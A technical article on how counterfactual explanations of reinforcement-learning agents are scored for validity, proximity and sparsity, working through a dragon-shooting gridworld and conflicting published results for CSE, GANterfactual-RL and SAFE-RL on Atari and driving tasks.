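# Validity, proximity and plausibility metrics for counterfactual explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

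## Counterfactual questions about a trained agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions. Such agents play video games, steer robots and move rental bicycles between docking stations. Most of them now rely on neural networks, and nobody can work out the reason for a decision by reading a network's weights. A counterfactual explanation instead shows a changed situation in which the same agent would have acted differently. For example, a person might explain a warehouse robot's detour by saying that it would have driven straight on if no worker had stood in the way. Any decision has many such explanations, most of them useless, so researchers score them. The usual metrics measure whether the action changes, how much the situation was altered, whether the altered situation is realistic, and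 whether the agent could reach it.

The literature on counterfactual explanations for reinforcement-learning agents is small. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers from 2024 or earlier and found five that explain an action with an edited state. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, present a software library that provides a single interface to several of these methods, and they still describe the approach as underexplored for these agents.

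### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent receives a state $s$, a description of the current situation, and takes an action $a$. The environment then moves to a new state, possibly at random, and returns a number, the reward. One run from a starting state to an end, such as a single game, is an episode. The agent's policy $\pi$ is its rule for acting: either it maps each state to one action, $\pi(s) = a$, or it gives each action a probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come:

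$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1}\, r_i$$

Here $T$ is the last step of the episode, $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Many methods also learn a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards.

A neural network policy typically outputs one number per action, either a probability or a Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. These numbers can change gradually with the input, but the action changes abruptly when a different action's number becomes the highest. When the two highest numbers are nearly equal, a very small edit to the input can be enough to change the action.

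### One grid and four edits

The running example is a small game adapted from the Stochastic GridWorld that Gajcin and Dusparic (2023) used to test their method in *RACCER*. An agent on a five-by-five grid has to shoot a dragon, which never moves. The agent can move UP, DOWN, LEFT or RIGHT, and it can SHOOT or CHOP. A shot succeeds only if the agent and dragon are in the same row or column with nothing between them. Trees and walls may occupy the middle column. The agent can chop down an obstacle from an adjacent cell, but a tree or wall may grow back in the column after any step. The agent loses 1 point for each action and 5 more for chopping through a wall. It gains 10 for the successful shot, which ends the episode.

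Nine numbers describe the state: the agent's column and row, the dragon's column and row, and the contents of the five middle-column cells from bottom to top, with 0 for empty, 1 for a tree and 2 for a wall. The agent stands at (1,3), the dragon at (5,3), and a wall at (3,3) blocks the line of fire. The trained agent goes UP. This is sensible because the shortest route around the wall takes five moves and a shot, for an undiscounted return of 4 if nothing grows in the way, while cutting through the wall would return only 2.

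An observer may still ask why the agent went UP and did not SHOOT. The situation in question is the query state $s$, and SHOOT is the target action $a'$. The answer takes the form of a counterfactual state $s'$, an edited version of the query state in which the agent does take the target action. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, and Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023), in *GANterfactual-RL*, pose the problem in nearly the same terms, which one line can hold:

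$$\min_{s'} \; d(s, s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

The function $d$ measures the distance between the two states. Olson and colleagues ask only that $s'$ differ minimally from $s$ "in some sense", and most of the later disagreement about metrics is over what that phrase should mean. Here are four candidate states for the grid. The example assumes that the network outputs SHOOT for all of them.

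| State | The nine numbers | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 1, 3, 5, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | none |
| A | 1, 3, 5, 3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | removes the wall |
| B | 4, 3, 5, 3, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | puts the agent at (4,3), beyond the wall |
| C | 1, 3, 1, 5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | puts the dragon at (1,5), in the agent's column |
| D | 1, 3, 5, 3, 0, 0, 1.6, 0, 0 | changes the wall's code from 2 to 1.6 |

The first three candidates can be put in ordinary words: if there had been no wall, if the agent had stood on the far side of it, or if the dragon had been directly above. Candidate D has no such description because the game has no object between a tree and a wall. The value 1.6 happens to change the network's output, but the line of fire is no clearer than before.

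Published examples are much like candidate A. In an example from Huber and colleagues, an agent playing Pac-Man does not take the shortest route to a pill in the top right corner, and a viewer cannot tell whether it is avoiding a ghost or has failed to find the route. When the ghost is removed, the agent takes the shortest route, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost. Olson and colleagues show a frame of Space Invaders in which removing a single enemy changes the agent's action from "move left and shoot" to "move right".

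Some researchers accept any state in which the agent's action changes, rather than requiring a particular target action. Gajcin and colleagues did this when they tested their library on a simulated bike-sharing scheme, because there were so many possible actions. Each action specifies a source station, a destination and a number of bikes. This version of the task is easier because the search can stop at whichever alternative action is nearest, so success rates on the two versions are not directly comparable.

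### Criteria made for classifiers

The criteria for a good counterfactual come from work on classifiers and scoring models, which map a single input to a category or a number. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, wanted people whom an automated system had turned down to learn what would have changed the result, without any account of the system's insides. A refused applicant with an income of £30,000 might hear that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal, in their terms, is the "closest possible world" with the other outcome, and they look for it by solving

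$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,\bigl(f_w(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

where $f_w$ is the trained model, $x$ the original input, $x'$ the edited one and $y'$ the wanted output. The first term penalises missing the wanted output, the second penalises distance, and in practice one raises $\lambda$ until the output comes close enough. Validity, whether the outcome changes, descends from the first term. Proximity, how small the total change is, descends from the second, and so in part does sparsity, how few features change, since some distance functions favour edits that leave most features alone.

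Wachter and colleagues introduced plausibility, whether the edited input could occur at all, as a warning. They noticed that their procedure was already familiar from research on adversarial perturbations, tiny edits that change a network's output without changing anything a person would consider relevant. They call such a perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", and they concluded that it matters at least as much that a counterfactual is possible as that it is close. In their own experiment, on a model of law students' grades that coded race as 0 or 1, the search proposed impossible values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −0.3. Candidate D has the same fault on the grid. In their experiment, Wachter and colleagues avoided it by running one search with race set to 0 and another with race set to 1, then keeping the closer result.

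A counterfactual shows that the decision depended on the features it changes, but it doesn't show whether the decision depended on the features it leaves alone. For example, candidate A leaves the dragon where it is, but candidate C shows that the dragon's position matters too. Work on agents sometimes relies on the weaker inference that an unchanged feature is irrelevant to the decision. Huber and colleagues explain that users of Olson's method could spot an agent blind to one object in Space Invaders because the counterfactuals never altered that object but often changed others. Such a pattern is fair evidence over many examples, but a single unchanged object shows very little.

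*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists seven properties that researchers wanted counterfactuals for classifiers to have. Besides the four above, these are actionability (the edit doesn't alter features that nobody can change), causality (the edited features remain consistent with one another) and recourse (a series of steps leads from the original input to the edited one). In an AIhub interview, *Counterfactual explanations for reinforcement learning* (2022), Gajcin said that there was little consensus on the best metrics and that each method took a slightly different approach.

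### What changes when the model is an agent

Like a classifier, an agent's network takes a list of features and outputs one choice, so the classifier methods run on it with little change. However, their scores may not mean the same thing for an agent, for three reasons.

Unlike loan applications, an agent's states are linked in time. A state in a game arises only from earlier states and actions, and the reason for a move may lie in the past or in a plan. Two states can therefore share almost every feature but be many actions apart. Gajcin and Dusparic give an example from chess. When asked for a position in which a certain move would be best, a method built for classifiers produced a board very similar to the original but impossible to reach from it by legal play.

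How much it matters that a counterfactual state can be reached depends on what the explanation is for. Gajcin and Dusparic want explanations to serve the purpose they serve for a loan applicant, which is to advise on how to get a better outcome. An unreachable state is worthless for that purpose. Olson and colleagues had acceptance testing in mind, where a user watches a replay, asks for counterfactuals at key frames, and judges whether the agent responds to the relevant parts of the picture. They deliberately set long-term behaviour aside, and such a tester has no obvious need for a path from the original state to the counterfactual one.

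Agents also lack a labelled dataset. A classifier's training data supply both the right answers and a sample of realistic inputs. An agent has only its reward, which specifies the desired behaviour indirectly, so a counterfactual state can show what the agent would do but not what it ought to do. Researchers usually replace the missing sample by letting the trained agent play and recording each state it meets with the action it chose. Huber and colleagues found that neighbouring frames in such recordings are similar, the same states recur across games, and some actions are rare. They made the agent act at random a fifth of the time to widen the range of states, discarded the states in which it had done so, removed duplicates and balanced the actions. The sample still depends on one policy, so it may omit states that the rules allow but this agent avoids.

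The third difference is that the environment may be random. An agent that sets out for a counterfactual state may not reach it, or may find on arrival that something else has changed. On the grid, for example, a tree can grow into the line of fire while the agent is walking. Gajcin and Dusparic point out that something similar can happen in lending, where a bank may raise its threshold while an applicant is following its advice. In many tasks that agents learn, however, chance is part of the rules, and an explainer with access to the environment can estimate its effect by running the same actions repeatedly.

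Gajcin and Dusparic propose letting explanations vary the agent's goal or priorities as well as its surroundings. The explanation for a self-driving taxi's indirect route might then be that it was going to collect a second passenger. The metrics for edited states don't measure changes to goals or priorities.

### Pixels, frames and simulators

"State" has more than one meaning in this literature. A video game keeps an internal record of where everything is, and a rendering function turns that record into an image. The network receives the image, or more generally an observation, which may leave out part of the record. Olson and colleagues use "state" for the image, and an edit to the image need not correspond to any change to the game's internal record.

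Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, based their criticism of saliency maps, heat maps of the pixels that most affect a network's output, on this gap. Editing pixels changes an image after the rendering function has produced it, and can create images that the function would never produce and on which the network's behaviour "may not be well-defined". They call an edit a distortion if it changes the pixels but not the game. The alternative is to edit the game's internal state and render a new image, which they did in Breakout, where heat maps had suggested that an agent aims the ball at tunnels through the bricks. When they mirrored the bricks, the ball and the paddle, the highlighted region did not follow the tunnel, so the popular interpretation did not hold for tunnels in general.

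Editing the internal record can alter relevant things besides the one under study. Atrey and colleagues call this a "fat-hand" intervention and give the example of moving the agent to a new position. Candidate B does this by moving the agent both past the wall and right up to the dragon, so an observer cannot tell from the change of action alone which of the two caused it.

Atari agents commonly receive the last four frames together, because a single image shows where a ball is but not which way it is going. The generator that Huber and colleagues trained edits only the latest frame, in colour, so that people can read it. To test the result on the agent, they copied the edited frame four times, which left no movement in the input. Even four copies of an unedited frame might lead the network to choose a different action than the real stack did, so some of the changes of action in such a test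 may come from the copying.

Access to the simulator removes this problem if the software allows its state to be changed. Atari games are closed programs, so *HackAtari* (2024) modifies them by overwriting the console's memory, either at every step or when a level starts. By 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations of over 33 games, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). It cannot change anything the game does not keep in memory, such as the position of the ladders in Kangaroo. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 of the games from scratch, so that a program can change an object's position between two steps and then derive both the list of visible objects and the image from the altered state. For the bike-sharing test, Gajcin and colleagues had to add a function that resets the simulation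 to any intermediate state.

Researchers use the related tools HackAtari and JAXtari to apply a modification chosen in advance and measure how far the score of an agent trained on the original game falls. This can expose shortcuts or goal misgeneralization, in which an agent pursues an unintended goal in unfamiliar conditions. Neither tool searches for the smallest edit that changes a particular action, but both provide a firm test of whether an edit is possible in the game. On the grid, for example, a simulator whose cells hold only 0, 1 or 2 cannot store candidate D, although the network accepts any nine numbers as input.

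## Validity: whether the agent changes its action

A counterfactual state is valid if the agent takes the target action in it. For a single query this is a yes/no test. Over many queries it becomes a rate, which Huber and colleagues define as

$$\text{Validity} = \frac{N_T}{N_T + N_F} = \frac{N_T}{N}$$

where $N_T$ is the number of generated states in which the agent takes the target action, $N_F$ is the number in which it does not, and $N$ is the total. All four candidates on the grid pass, so validity alone cannot separate the removal of the wall from the meaningless value 1.6.

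The formula does not specify which changes of action count, whether the agent itself has to confirm them, or what input it receives during the test. Researchers have chosen differently, and some of these choices can change a reported validity rate by tens of percentage points.

### What counts as a change

Gajcin and Dusparic define validity as requiring a particular action only if the user names one. Otherwise any other action counts, so a state can be valid without answering the user's question. On the grid, the routes above and below the wall are equally long, so a tree at (3,4) may be enough to send the agent DOWN instead of UP. That change would count as valid, but it wouldn't explain to an observer why the agent did not SHOOT.

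The two versions also have different chance levels. Suppose a game has $k$ actions and the tester draws each target at random from the $k-1$ actions the agent did not take. A generator that always changes the action, but ignores which action the tester asked for, scores $1/(k-1)$, which is 25% with five actions and 20% with six. Under the looser version, where any other action counts, the same generator scores 100%. Gajcin and colleagues used the looser version in their bike-sharing test. Five stations and transfers of up to ten bikes allow roughly 250 actions, so sending six bikes instead of seven counted as a change.

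The usual test requires only that the target action have the highest probability. If SHOOT has probability 0.34 and UP has 0.33, the state is valid for SHOOT, although an agent that samples its actions from these probabilities would shoot only about a third of the time. A stricter test requires the target action's probability, $\pi(a' \mid s')$, to be at least a threshold $\tau$, such as 0.9. Fewer states pass this test, but in those that do, the agent clearly prefers the target action.

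The thing that changes need not be an action at all. Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues (2022), in *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked for states that change an outcome variable, a quantity that describes the agent's situation or behaviour. They used three: the return the agent expects, its confidence (how concentrated its action probabilities are), and riskiness, the gap in value between its best and worst actions. A user might ask, for instance, what would make a street scene riskier in the eyes of a self-driving car, and learn that jaywalkers would. With $y_q$ for the outcome in the query state and $y_c$ for the outcome in the counterfactual state, the test is

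$$\kappa = \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}\,[\,y_c \neq y_q\,] & \text{if the outcome is a category} \\ \mathbb{1}\,[\,s\,(y_c - y_q) \geq \epsilon\,] & \text{if the outcome is a number} \end{cases}$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, $s$ is $+1$ for a requested increase and $-1$ for a decrease, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest change that counts. (The paper prints the numeric condition as $y_c - y_q \geq s\epsilon$. An unedited state would satisfy that whenever the user asked for a decrease, so the form above is presumably the intended one.) For confidence and riskiness, which run from −1 to 1, they set $\epsilon$ to 0.5. A numeric outcome makes the arbitrary part of the test visible, since anyone can raise the validity rate by lowering $\epsilon$.

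Yeh and colleagues also judged validity without running the agent. They assumed an inspector who has recordings of an agent's behaviour but cannot run the agent or its environment. They trained an autoencoder on such recordings to compress each observation into a short list of numbers, the latent vector, and to both rebuild the observation and predict the outcome variables from that vector. One of their methods shifts the latent vector step by step in the direction that changes the predicted outcome. Another moves it towards a recorded state that already has the wanted outcome. Both stop at the first point where the prediction satisfies $\kappa$. In 600 queries for each of three environments, the stepwise method produced a valid state 97 to 99% of the time and the other method 50 to 67%.

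These rates measure agreement with the same predictor that steered the search. Yeh and colleagues report that its mean squared error on unseen recordings was under 0.1, with outcomes scaled from −1 to 1. If the error was close to 0.1, predictions typically miss by about 0.3, which is a large part of the required change of 0.5. The predictor may also do worse on the edited states, which are unlike the recordings used to measure its error. Using a predictor is reasonable when nobody can run the agent, but a 97% rate measured this way is not equivalent to one measured on the agent itself.

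Gajcin and Dusparic extend validity to plans and policies, defining it as the extent to which the agent takes the desired action or follows the desired plan or policy. They point out that a passenger is unlikely to ask why a self-driving car altered its steering angle slightly, but may well ask why it chose one road over another. A plan is harder to test than an action. For example, an observer might ask why the agent on the grid does not cut through the wall. Replacing the wall with a tree, which is easier to chop through, would make cutting through the better plan, and the agent's first move would then be RIGHT. But one of the shortest routes around the obstacle also starts with RIGHT, so that move alone does not show which plan the agent is following. A tester would have to let the agent act for several steps and, because the environment is random, repeat the run.

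### One edited frame for an agent that sees four

Huber and colleagues tested their counterfactuals by copying one edited frame four times, which removes all movement from the agent's input. Using single frames also causes a problem during training, because each recorded frame is labeled with an action that the agent chose after seeing four frames. In Pong, for example, two identical frames may have different labels because the ball was rising in one and falling in the other, and a network that sees only one frame cannot learn to tell these cases apart.

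Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024), in *SAFE-RL*, criticised the repeated frame for this reason and recorded all four frames in greyscale, along with a colour version of the latest. Their generator edits the whole set, so the agent receives four distinct frames and the viewer sees the colour one. This removes the mismatch, but the four edited frames now have to be consistent with one another. For example, if the generator adds a car to a motorway scene, the car must move at a believable speed from frame to frame, which the validity test does not check.

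When only one edited frame is available, the tester can feed the agent four copies of the unedited frame to check whether copying alone changes its action. If it does, a "success" on that query is weak evidence that the edit changed the action.

### How three generators pursue the target action

Three methods for image-based agents train a generator, a network that produces the edited frame. They differ mainly in how they use the agent's choice of action during training.

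Olson and colleagues approached the action change indirectly, in a method that later papers call CSE (counterfactual state explanations). They split the agent's network into a part $A$, which turns the input frames into a latent vector $z$, and a part $\pi$, which turns $z$ into action probabilities. A separate encoder $E$ compresses the current frame into 16 numbers, and the generator redraws the frame from these numbers and the action probabilities. When they trained the generator only to redraw frames accurately, it made no use of the probabilities, since the encoder's output was enough. They therefore added a discriminator, a network that learns to predict the action probabilities from $E(s)$, and trained the encoder to make the discriminator's predictions as uncertain as possible, so that information about the action has to reach the generator through the probabilities.

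To make a counterfactual, one changes those probabilities and redraws the frame. Setting the target action's probability to 1 could produce unrepresentative images, because the agent rarely outputs such a distribution. Olson and colleagues instead search a compressed version of the agent's latent space, which they obtained by training a second encoder $E_w$ and decoder $D_w$:

$$z_w^{*} = \arg\min_{z_w} \Bigl\{ \lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\bigr) \Bigr\}$$

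The first term keeps the new point near the query's point, and the second falls as the target action $a'$ becomes more probable. The generator receives the action probabilities decoded from $z_w^{*}$ and generates the frame. So the target action controls the point in latent space, but training never checks whether the agent takes this action when it sees the generated frame.

GANterfactual-RL, the method of Huber and colleagues, brings the action into the training of the picture itself. It sorts recorded frames into one group per action and learns to translate a frame from its own group into another, much as existing networks turn photographs of horses into zebras. The design is a generative adversarial network, in which a generator produces images while a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Here the discriminator has a second output, $D_{cls}$, which learns to imitate the agent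 by predicting its action from a frame. Two losses, quantities that training makes as small as possible, handle the action:

$$\mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log D_{cls}(a \mid s)], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{cls}^{a'} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log D_{cls}(a' \mid G(s, a'))]$$

The left-hand loss trains the imitation on real frames and the agent's recorded actions. The right-hand loss trains the generator $G$ to draw frames that the imitation assigns to the target action. A further loss requires that translating a frame to the target action and back restores the original, which discourages needless edits. The method uses the agent only to label the recordings, so it works for any agent, whatever its internal design. Its weakness is that the imitation can assign a frame to the target action when the agent would choose a different one.

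In SAFE-RL, Samadi and colleagues replaced the imitation with the agent:

$$\mathcal{L}_{G}^{cls} = \mathbb{E}\,[-\log \pi(a' \mid s')]$$

This loss is small only if the real policy gives the target action a high probability in the edited state. The generator's training runs through the agent's network, so the method needs the agent's weights. It also uses them to compute a saliency map of the query. One extra loss penalises edits outside the salient regions, and another trains the generator to predict the agent's saliency map for the edited frames.

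An experiment in the paper suggests that the gain in validity comes mostly from training the generator to predict the agent's saliency, and that the direct loss, which uses the real policy, does little by itself. On a motorway driving task, validity was 77% with the direct loss and neither saliency loss, close to the 74% that GANterfactual-RL reached with the same agent. Adding only the penalty on edits outside the salient regions gave 81%, adding only the saliency prediction gave 95%, and adding both gave 100%. The experiment covers one agent in one environment.

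### The same methods with opposite results

Huber et al. and Samadi et al. each compared their own method with CSE on Ms Pacman and Space Invaders, and got opposite results. The table gives the range of validity across the agents in each test, as a percentage.

| Test | Agents | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huber and colleagues, Ms Pacman | 3 | 20–28 | 46–59 | – |
| Huber and colleagues, Space Invaders | 2 | 17–18 | 53–70 | – |
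| Samadi and colleagues, Ms Pacman | 3 | 76–100 | 25–41 | 39–43 |
| Samadi and colleagues, Space Invaders | 3 | 71–100 | 30–35 | 46–57 |
| Samadi and colleagues, Pong | 3 | 71–96 | 66–85 | 94–100 |
| Samadi and colleagues, motorway | 3 | 81–100 | 74–78 | 99–100 |
| Samadi and colleagues, roundabout | 3 | training failed | 28–82 | 60–100 |

In the 2023 measurements, CSE's validity was close to chance. A generator that changed the action but ignored which action was requested would have scored up to 25% on Ms Pacman, where the agents had five actions, and up to 20% on Space Invaders, where they had six. Huber and colleagues suggest that CSE scored poorly because the target action was not linked to the final pixels. In 2024 the same method reached 100% on both games for two of the three agents, well above SAFE-RL.

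The agents differed, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Samadi and colleagues used agents from a standard software library, while Huber and colleagues trained their own for Ms Pacman and used two from Olson and colleagues for Space Invaders. Those two were trained with an algorithm called A3C. CSE scored 71% for one of the later agents, which was trained with the closely related A2C, so the training algorithm alone can hardly account for the rise from 18% to 71%.

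How the recordings are prepared also matters, but less. When Huber and colleagues skipped their cleaning steps for one Ms Pacman agent, the validity of GANterfactual-RL fell from 59% to 45%. Noisier recordings could therefore explain much of that method's lower scores on Ms Pacman in 2024. They cannot explain why CSE improved at the same time, and they less easily explain the drop on Space Invaders, because Huber and colleagues had not balanced the actions or, in general, removed duplicates for that game.

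Tuning is a more plausible explanation. Huber and colleagues ran CSE with the published code and settings, changing only the size of one layer to fit the Ms Pacman agents. Samadi and colleagues tried several sizes for each of CSE's three latent spaces and kept the combination with the best results. However, poorly matched settings don't readily explain the 17 to 18% results on Space Invaders, because there Huber and colleagues used CSE's own settings on agents that CSE's developers had trained.

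Samadi and colleagues attribute the perfect scores to overfitting. They observed that on these two games CSE changed the agent's action in every test case but produced repeated scenes. It is unclear how they scored CSE, because they define validity by the target action but also state that a CSE user cannot choose one, even though the search equation above contains $a'$. If they counted any change of action as valid, a single stock scene would pass every query except those in which the agent had already chosen the action that the scene triggers. If they required the target action, a single scene could score only about 20% on Space Invaders, and a perfect score would need at least one stock scene per action.

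CSE's design makes the second possibility quite plausible. Its generator takes two inputs, the compressed query and the action probabilities. If it relies almost entirely on the compressed query, it reproduces the query and the agent's action stays the same, while if it relies almost entirely on the probabilities, it can draw one stock scene for each action regardless of the query. A weight in the training loss shifts the balance between the two inputs, and Olson and colleagues found that low values gave nearly imperceptible changes while high values gave distorted frames. The two sets of experiments may have balanced the inputs differently, but this is conjecture.

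The figures therefore don't establish whether CSE or GANterfactual-RL is better at changing an agent's action. The comparison between GANterfactual-RL and SAFE-RL is more consistent, since SAFE-RL had the higher validity for all fifteen combinations of agent and environment. However, SAFE-RL's developers produced all fifteen results, using the same training settings for both methods. The 2026 library of Gajcin and colleagues doesn't provide an independent check because it includes neither CSE nor SAFE-RL. Its results also give only the share of queries that received an explanation, with no separate validity rate.

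### What a high score rewards

A generator that draws stock scenes can fully satisfy the validity test while explaining nothing about the query. Its frames show some situation in which the agent moves left, but not what would have to change in the present situation for it to do so. Validity considers only the query's original action, so it cannot detect this failure. Samadi and colleagues noticed the problem only by looking at the frames.

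The test also doesn't check whether the picture makes sense. Saulières reproduces an example in which a Ms Pacman agent moves right and the user wants to know when it would move left. In the frame that CSE generated, Ms Pacman has disappeared. Saulières calls the frame unconvincing because it is supposed to show a move to the left by a character who isn't there. The agent's network outputs an action for any array of pixels, so such a frame counts as a success if that action is "left". This one may well have failed, since CSE's measured validity on this game was at most 28%. Olson and colleagues found a similar fault in Seaquest, a game in which the player steers a submarine. Their generator drew the submarine in two places at once, although no training frame contained two submarines.

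When a search optimises validity together with closeness to the query, the change may be too small to see, because the closest valid state lies just across the boundary where the action changes. Both latent-space searches by Yeh and colleagues are designed to stop just past this boundary. Olson and colleagues found that the closest point in their latent space with a different action often produced an image with very little or no change. For their user study, they therefore chose the alternative action that required the largest move in latent space, so that participants could see a difference.

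Counterfactuals for states near the decision boundary can also mislead viewers about the reason for a decision. In one example from Samadi and colleagues, a car on a motorway is already at top speed, and its agent gives equal probability to "faster" and "idle". SAFE-RL changes the action from "faster" to "idle" by closing off the lane to the right. A viewer may conclude that the agent chose "faster" because the lane was free, but with the two actions equally likely, almost any edit might have changed its choice.

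Requiring a high probability for the target action would rule out such near-ties, but it would not make the states more meaningful. Olson and colleagues rejected the probability $\pi(s', a')$ as a metric because it can be high for adversarial perturbations and for images that people immediately recognise as not coming from the game. The same objection applies to the yes/no test, because any state in which the target action has a probability close to 1 also passes that test.

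## Proximity and sparsity: how much of the state was changed

A generator that always produces the same scene for a given action can pass the validity test on every query, but its scenes will look unlike most of the query states. Distance scores can therefore reveal this failure when validity scores do not. On Ms Pacman, where Samadi and colleagues noticed that CSE repeated the same scenes, CSE changed 90 to 93% of the pixels, while SAFE-RL changed 56 to 57%.

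Proximity measures the total size of an edit, and sparsity measures how many features or pixels it changes. Small edits are preferable because unnecessary changes can mislead. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, imagines a refused loan applicant who sees a version of her application that succeeds. If this version also changes her gender from female to male, she will think her gender contributed to the refusal, even if the model ignores it. Similarly, an edit to the grid that removes the wall and also adds a tree at (3,5) would still make the agent SHOOT, but an observer might conclude that the tree mattered.

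Proximity and sparsity scores mean little for an edit that doesn't change the agent's action. A generator that returned the query state unchanged would score perfectly on both, so averages are informative only if they include just the valid counterfactual states.

### States made of features

For a state with $n$ numeric features, the two basic measures are

$$\lVert s - s' \rVert_1 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} |s_i - s'_i|, \qquad \lVert s - s' \rVert_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[s_i \neq s'_i]$$

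The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes, and the L0 distance counts how many features changed. L1 depends on the units or codes used for each feature. On the grid, for instance, removing the wall gives an L1 distance of 2 only because the game uses 2 as the code for a wall. If the codes for trees and walls were swapped, the same edit would give a distance of 1.

Yeh and colleagues avoid this problem by treating categories and quantities differently:

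$$\text{odiff}(s, s') = \sum_{i} \begin{cases} \mathbb{1}[s_i \neq s'_i] & \text{if feature } i \text{ is a category} \\ |s_i - s'_i| \,/\, W_i & \text{if feature } i \text{ is a number} \end{cases}$$

$W_i$ is the width of the feature's range, so a numeric feature contributes at most 1. Grid coordinates run from 1 to 5, so their $W_i$ is 4, and the contents of a cell are categorical. The three measures rank the four candidates differently.

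| Candidate | L1 | L0 | Mixed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: removes the wall | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B: moves the agent past the wall | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| C: moves the dragon | 6 | 2 | 1.5 |
| D: changes the wall's code to 1.6 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 |

In L1 distance, the meaningless candidate D is five times closer to the query than the next-closest candidate. The mixed distance removes that advantage but makes B the closest candidate, ahead of the one that removes the wall. Both rankings result from decisions about units rather than anything about the game, so a paper has to report those decisions before readers can interpret its distances.

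Yeh and colleagues used the mixed distance to compare their two latent-space searches with a simple alternative, picking the nearest recorded state that already has the wanted outcome. They tested all three methods on Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart; Canniballs, a grid game in which it eats weaker creatures; and a battle scenario in StarCraft II. The table gives each distance as a percentage of the distance to that nearest recorded state.

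| Environment | Nearest recorded state | Search towards a recorded state | Stepwise search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 1.28 | 0.86 (67%) | 0.99 (77%) |
| Canniballs | 1,755 | 5.5 (0.3%) | 18.9 (1.1%) |
| StarCraft II | 1,746 | 1,235 (71%) | 83 (5%) |

The raw distances cannot be compared across environments, because a Cartpole state has only four numbers while states in the other two games describe a whole map in layers of cells. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* (Keane, Kenny and colleagues, 2021) recommends a ratio like the percentages in the table, because it shows whether a method's counterfactuals are closer than those already in the data. The paper adds that the assumption that closer counterfactuals are better still has to be tested. In one of its examples, from brain-signal recordings, a synthetic counterfactual is a tenth as far from the original as the nearest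 recorded one is, but it contains a spike that a statistical test flags as unlike the data.

An average distance can also make a method look better than it is if the method succeeds only on easy queries. The search towards a recorded state failed on a third to a half of queries. Yeh and colleagues therefore also plot the share of valid counterfactuals that lie within each distance of their query, which shows both how often a method succeeds and how far its counterfactuals are from the queries.

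Fewer changes are not always better. According to Keane and colleagues, papers that set a sparsity target choose anything from one or two changed features to as many as 30, mostly based on intuition. In the only direct tests they found, run by a group at the University of Ulm, participants rated explanations with two or three changes well above those with one. Keane and colleagues suggest reporting how many counterfactuals change one feature, how many change two, and so on. Their review covers classifiers, so the best number for a game state may be different.

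### States made of pixels

For images, Huber and colleagues rescale both measures to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_1}{255 \cdot S}, \qquad \text{Sparsity} = 1 - \frac{\lVert s - s' \rVert_0}{S}$$

$S$ is the number of colour values in the frame (3 × width × height), and 255 is the largest possible change to one value. On both metrics, a score of 1 means no change, so higher is better.

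Samadi and colleagues also use the names proximity and sparsity, but they report the average size of the change and the percentage of pixels that changed, so lower is better. RACCER also reports the changed share. Because of this reversal, similar sparsity scores can describe very different amounts of change. Huber and colleagues report a sparsity of 0.73 for GANterfactual-RL on one Ms Pacman agent trained with DQN, which means that 27% of the values changed. Samadi and colleagues report 73.57% for the same method on an agent also trained with DQN, which means that about 74% of the pixels changed.

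The normalised proximity score is also hard to read. Take a frame of 160 by 170 pixels, roughly an Atari screen without its score line, and erase a white object of 10 by 10 pixels from a black background:

$$\text{Proximity} = 1 - \frac{10 \times 10}{160 \times 170} = 1 - \frac{100}{27{,}200} \approx 0.996$$

Moving the object changes twice as many pixels as erasing it, because the edit must also redraw it elsewhere, and scores 0.993. Erasing a ball of two by four pixels scores 0.9997, although no object in Pong matters more. Nearly every sensible edit to such a game therefore scores above 0.99.

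The average scores that Huber and colleagues published lie between 0.992 and 0.998. A score of 0.992 corresponds to changing about two of the 10-by-10 objects, and 0.998 to changing about half of one. GANterfactual-RL scored higher than CSE for all five agents, but the gap was only 0.003 to 0.005, and the standard deviations ran from 0.001 to 0.004. Subtracting each score from 1 gives the average change. For the two Space Invaders agents, this was 0.005 with CSE and 0.002 with GANterfactual-RL, so CSE changed the frames about two and a half times as much.

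Proximity can give the same score to a small change in every value and a large change in a few. Making every value in the frame brighter by one level out of 255 gives a proximity of $1 - 1/255$, or about 0.996. Nobody would notice this edit, but it scores the same as the disappearance of an object. Sparsity distinguishes the two, at 0.996 for the missing object and 0 for the brighter frame.

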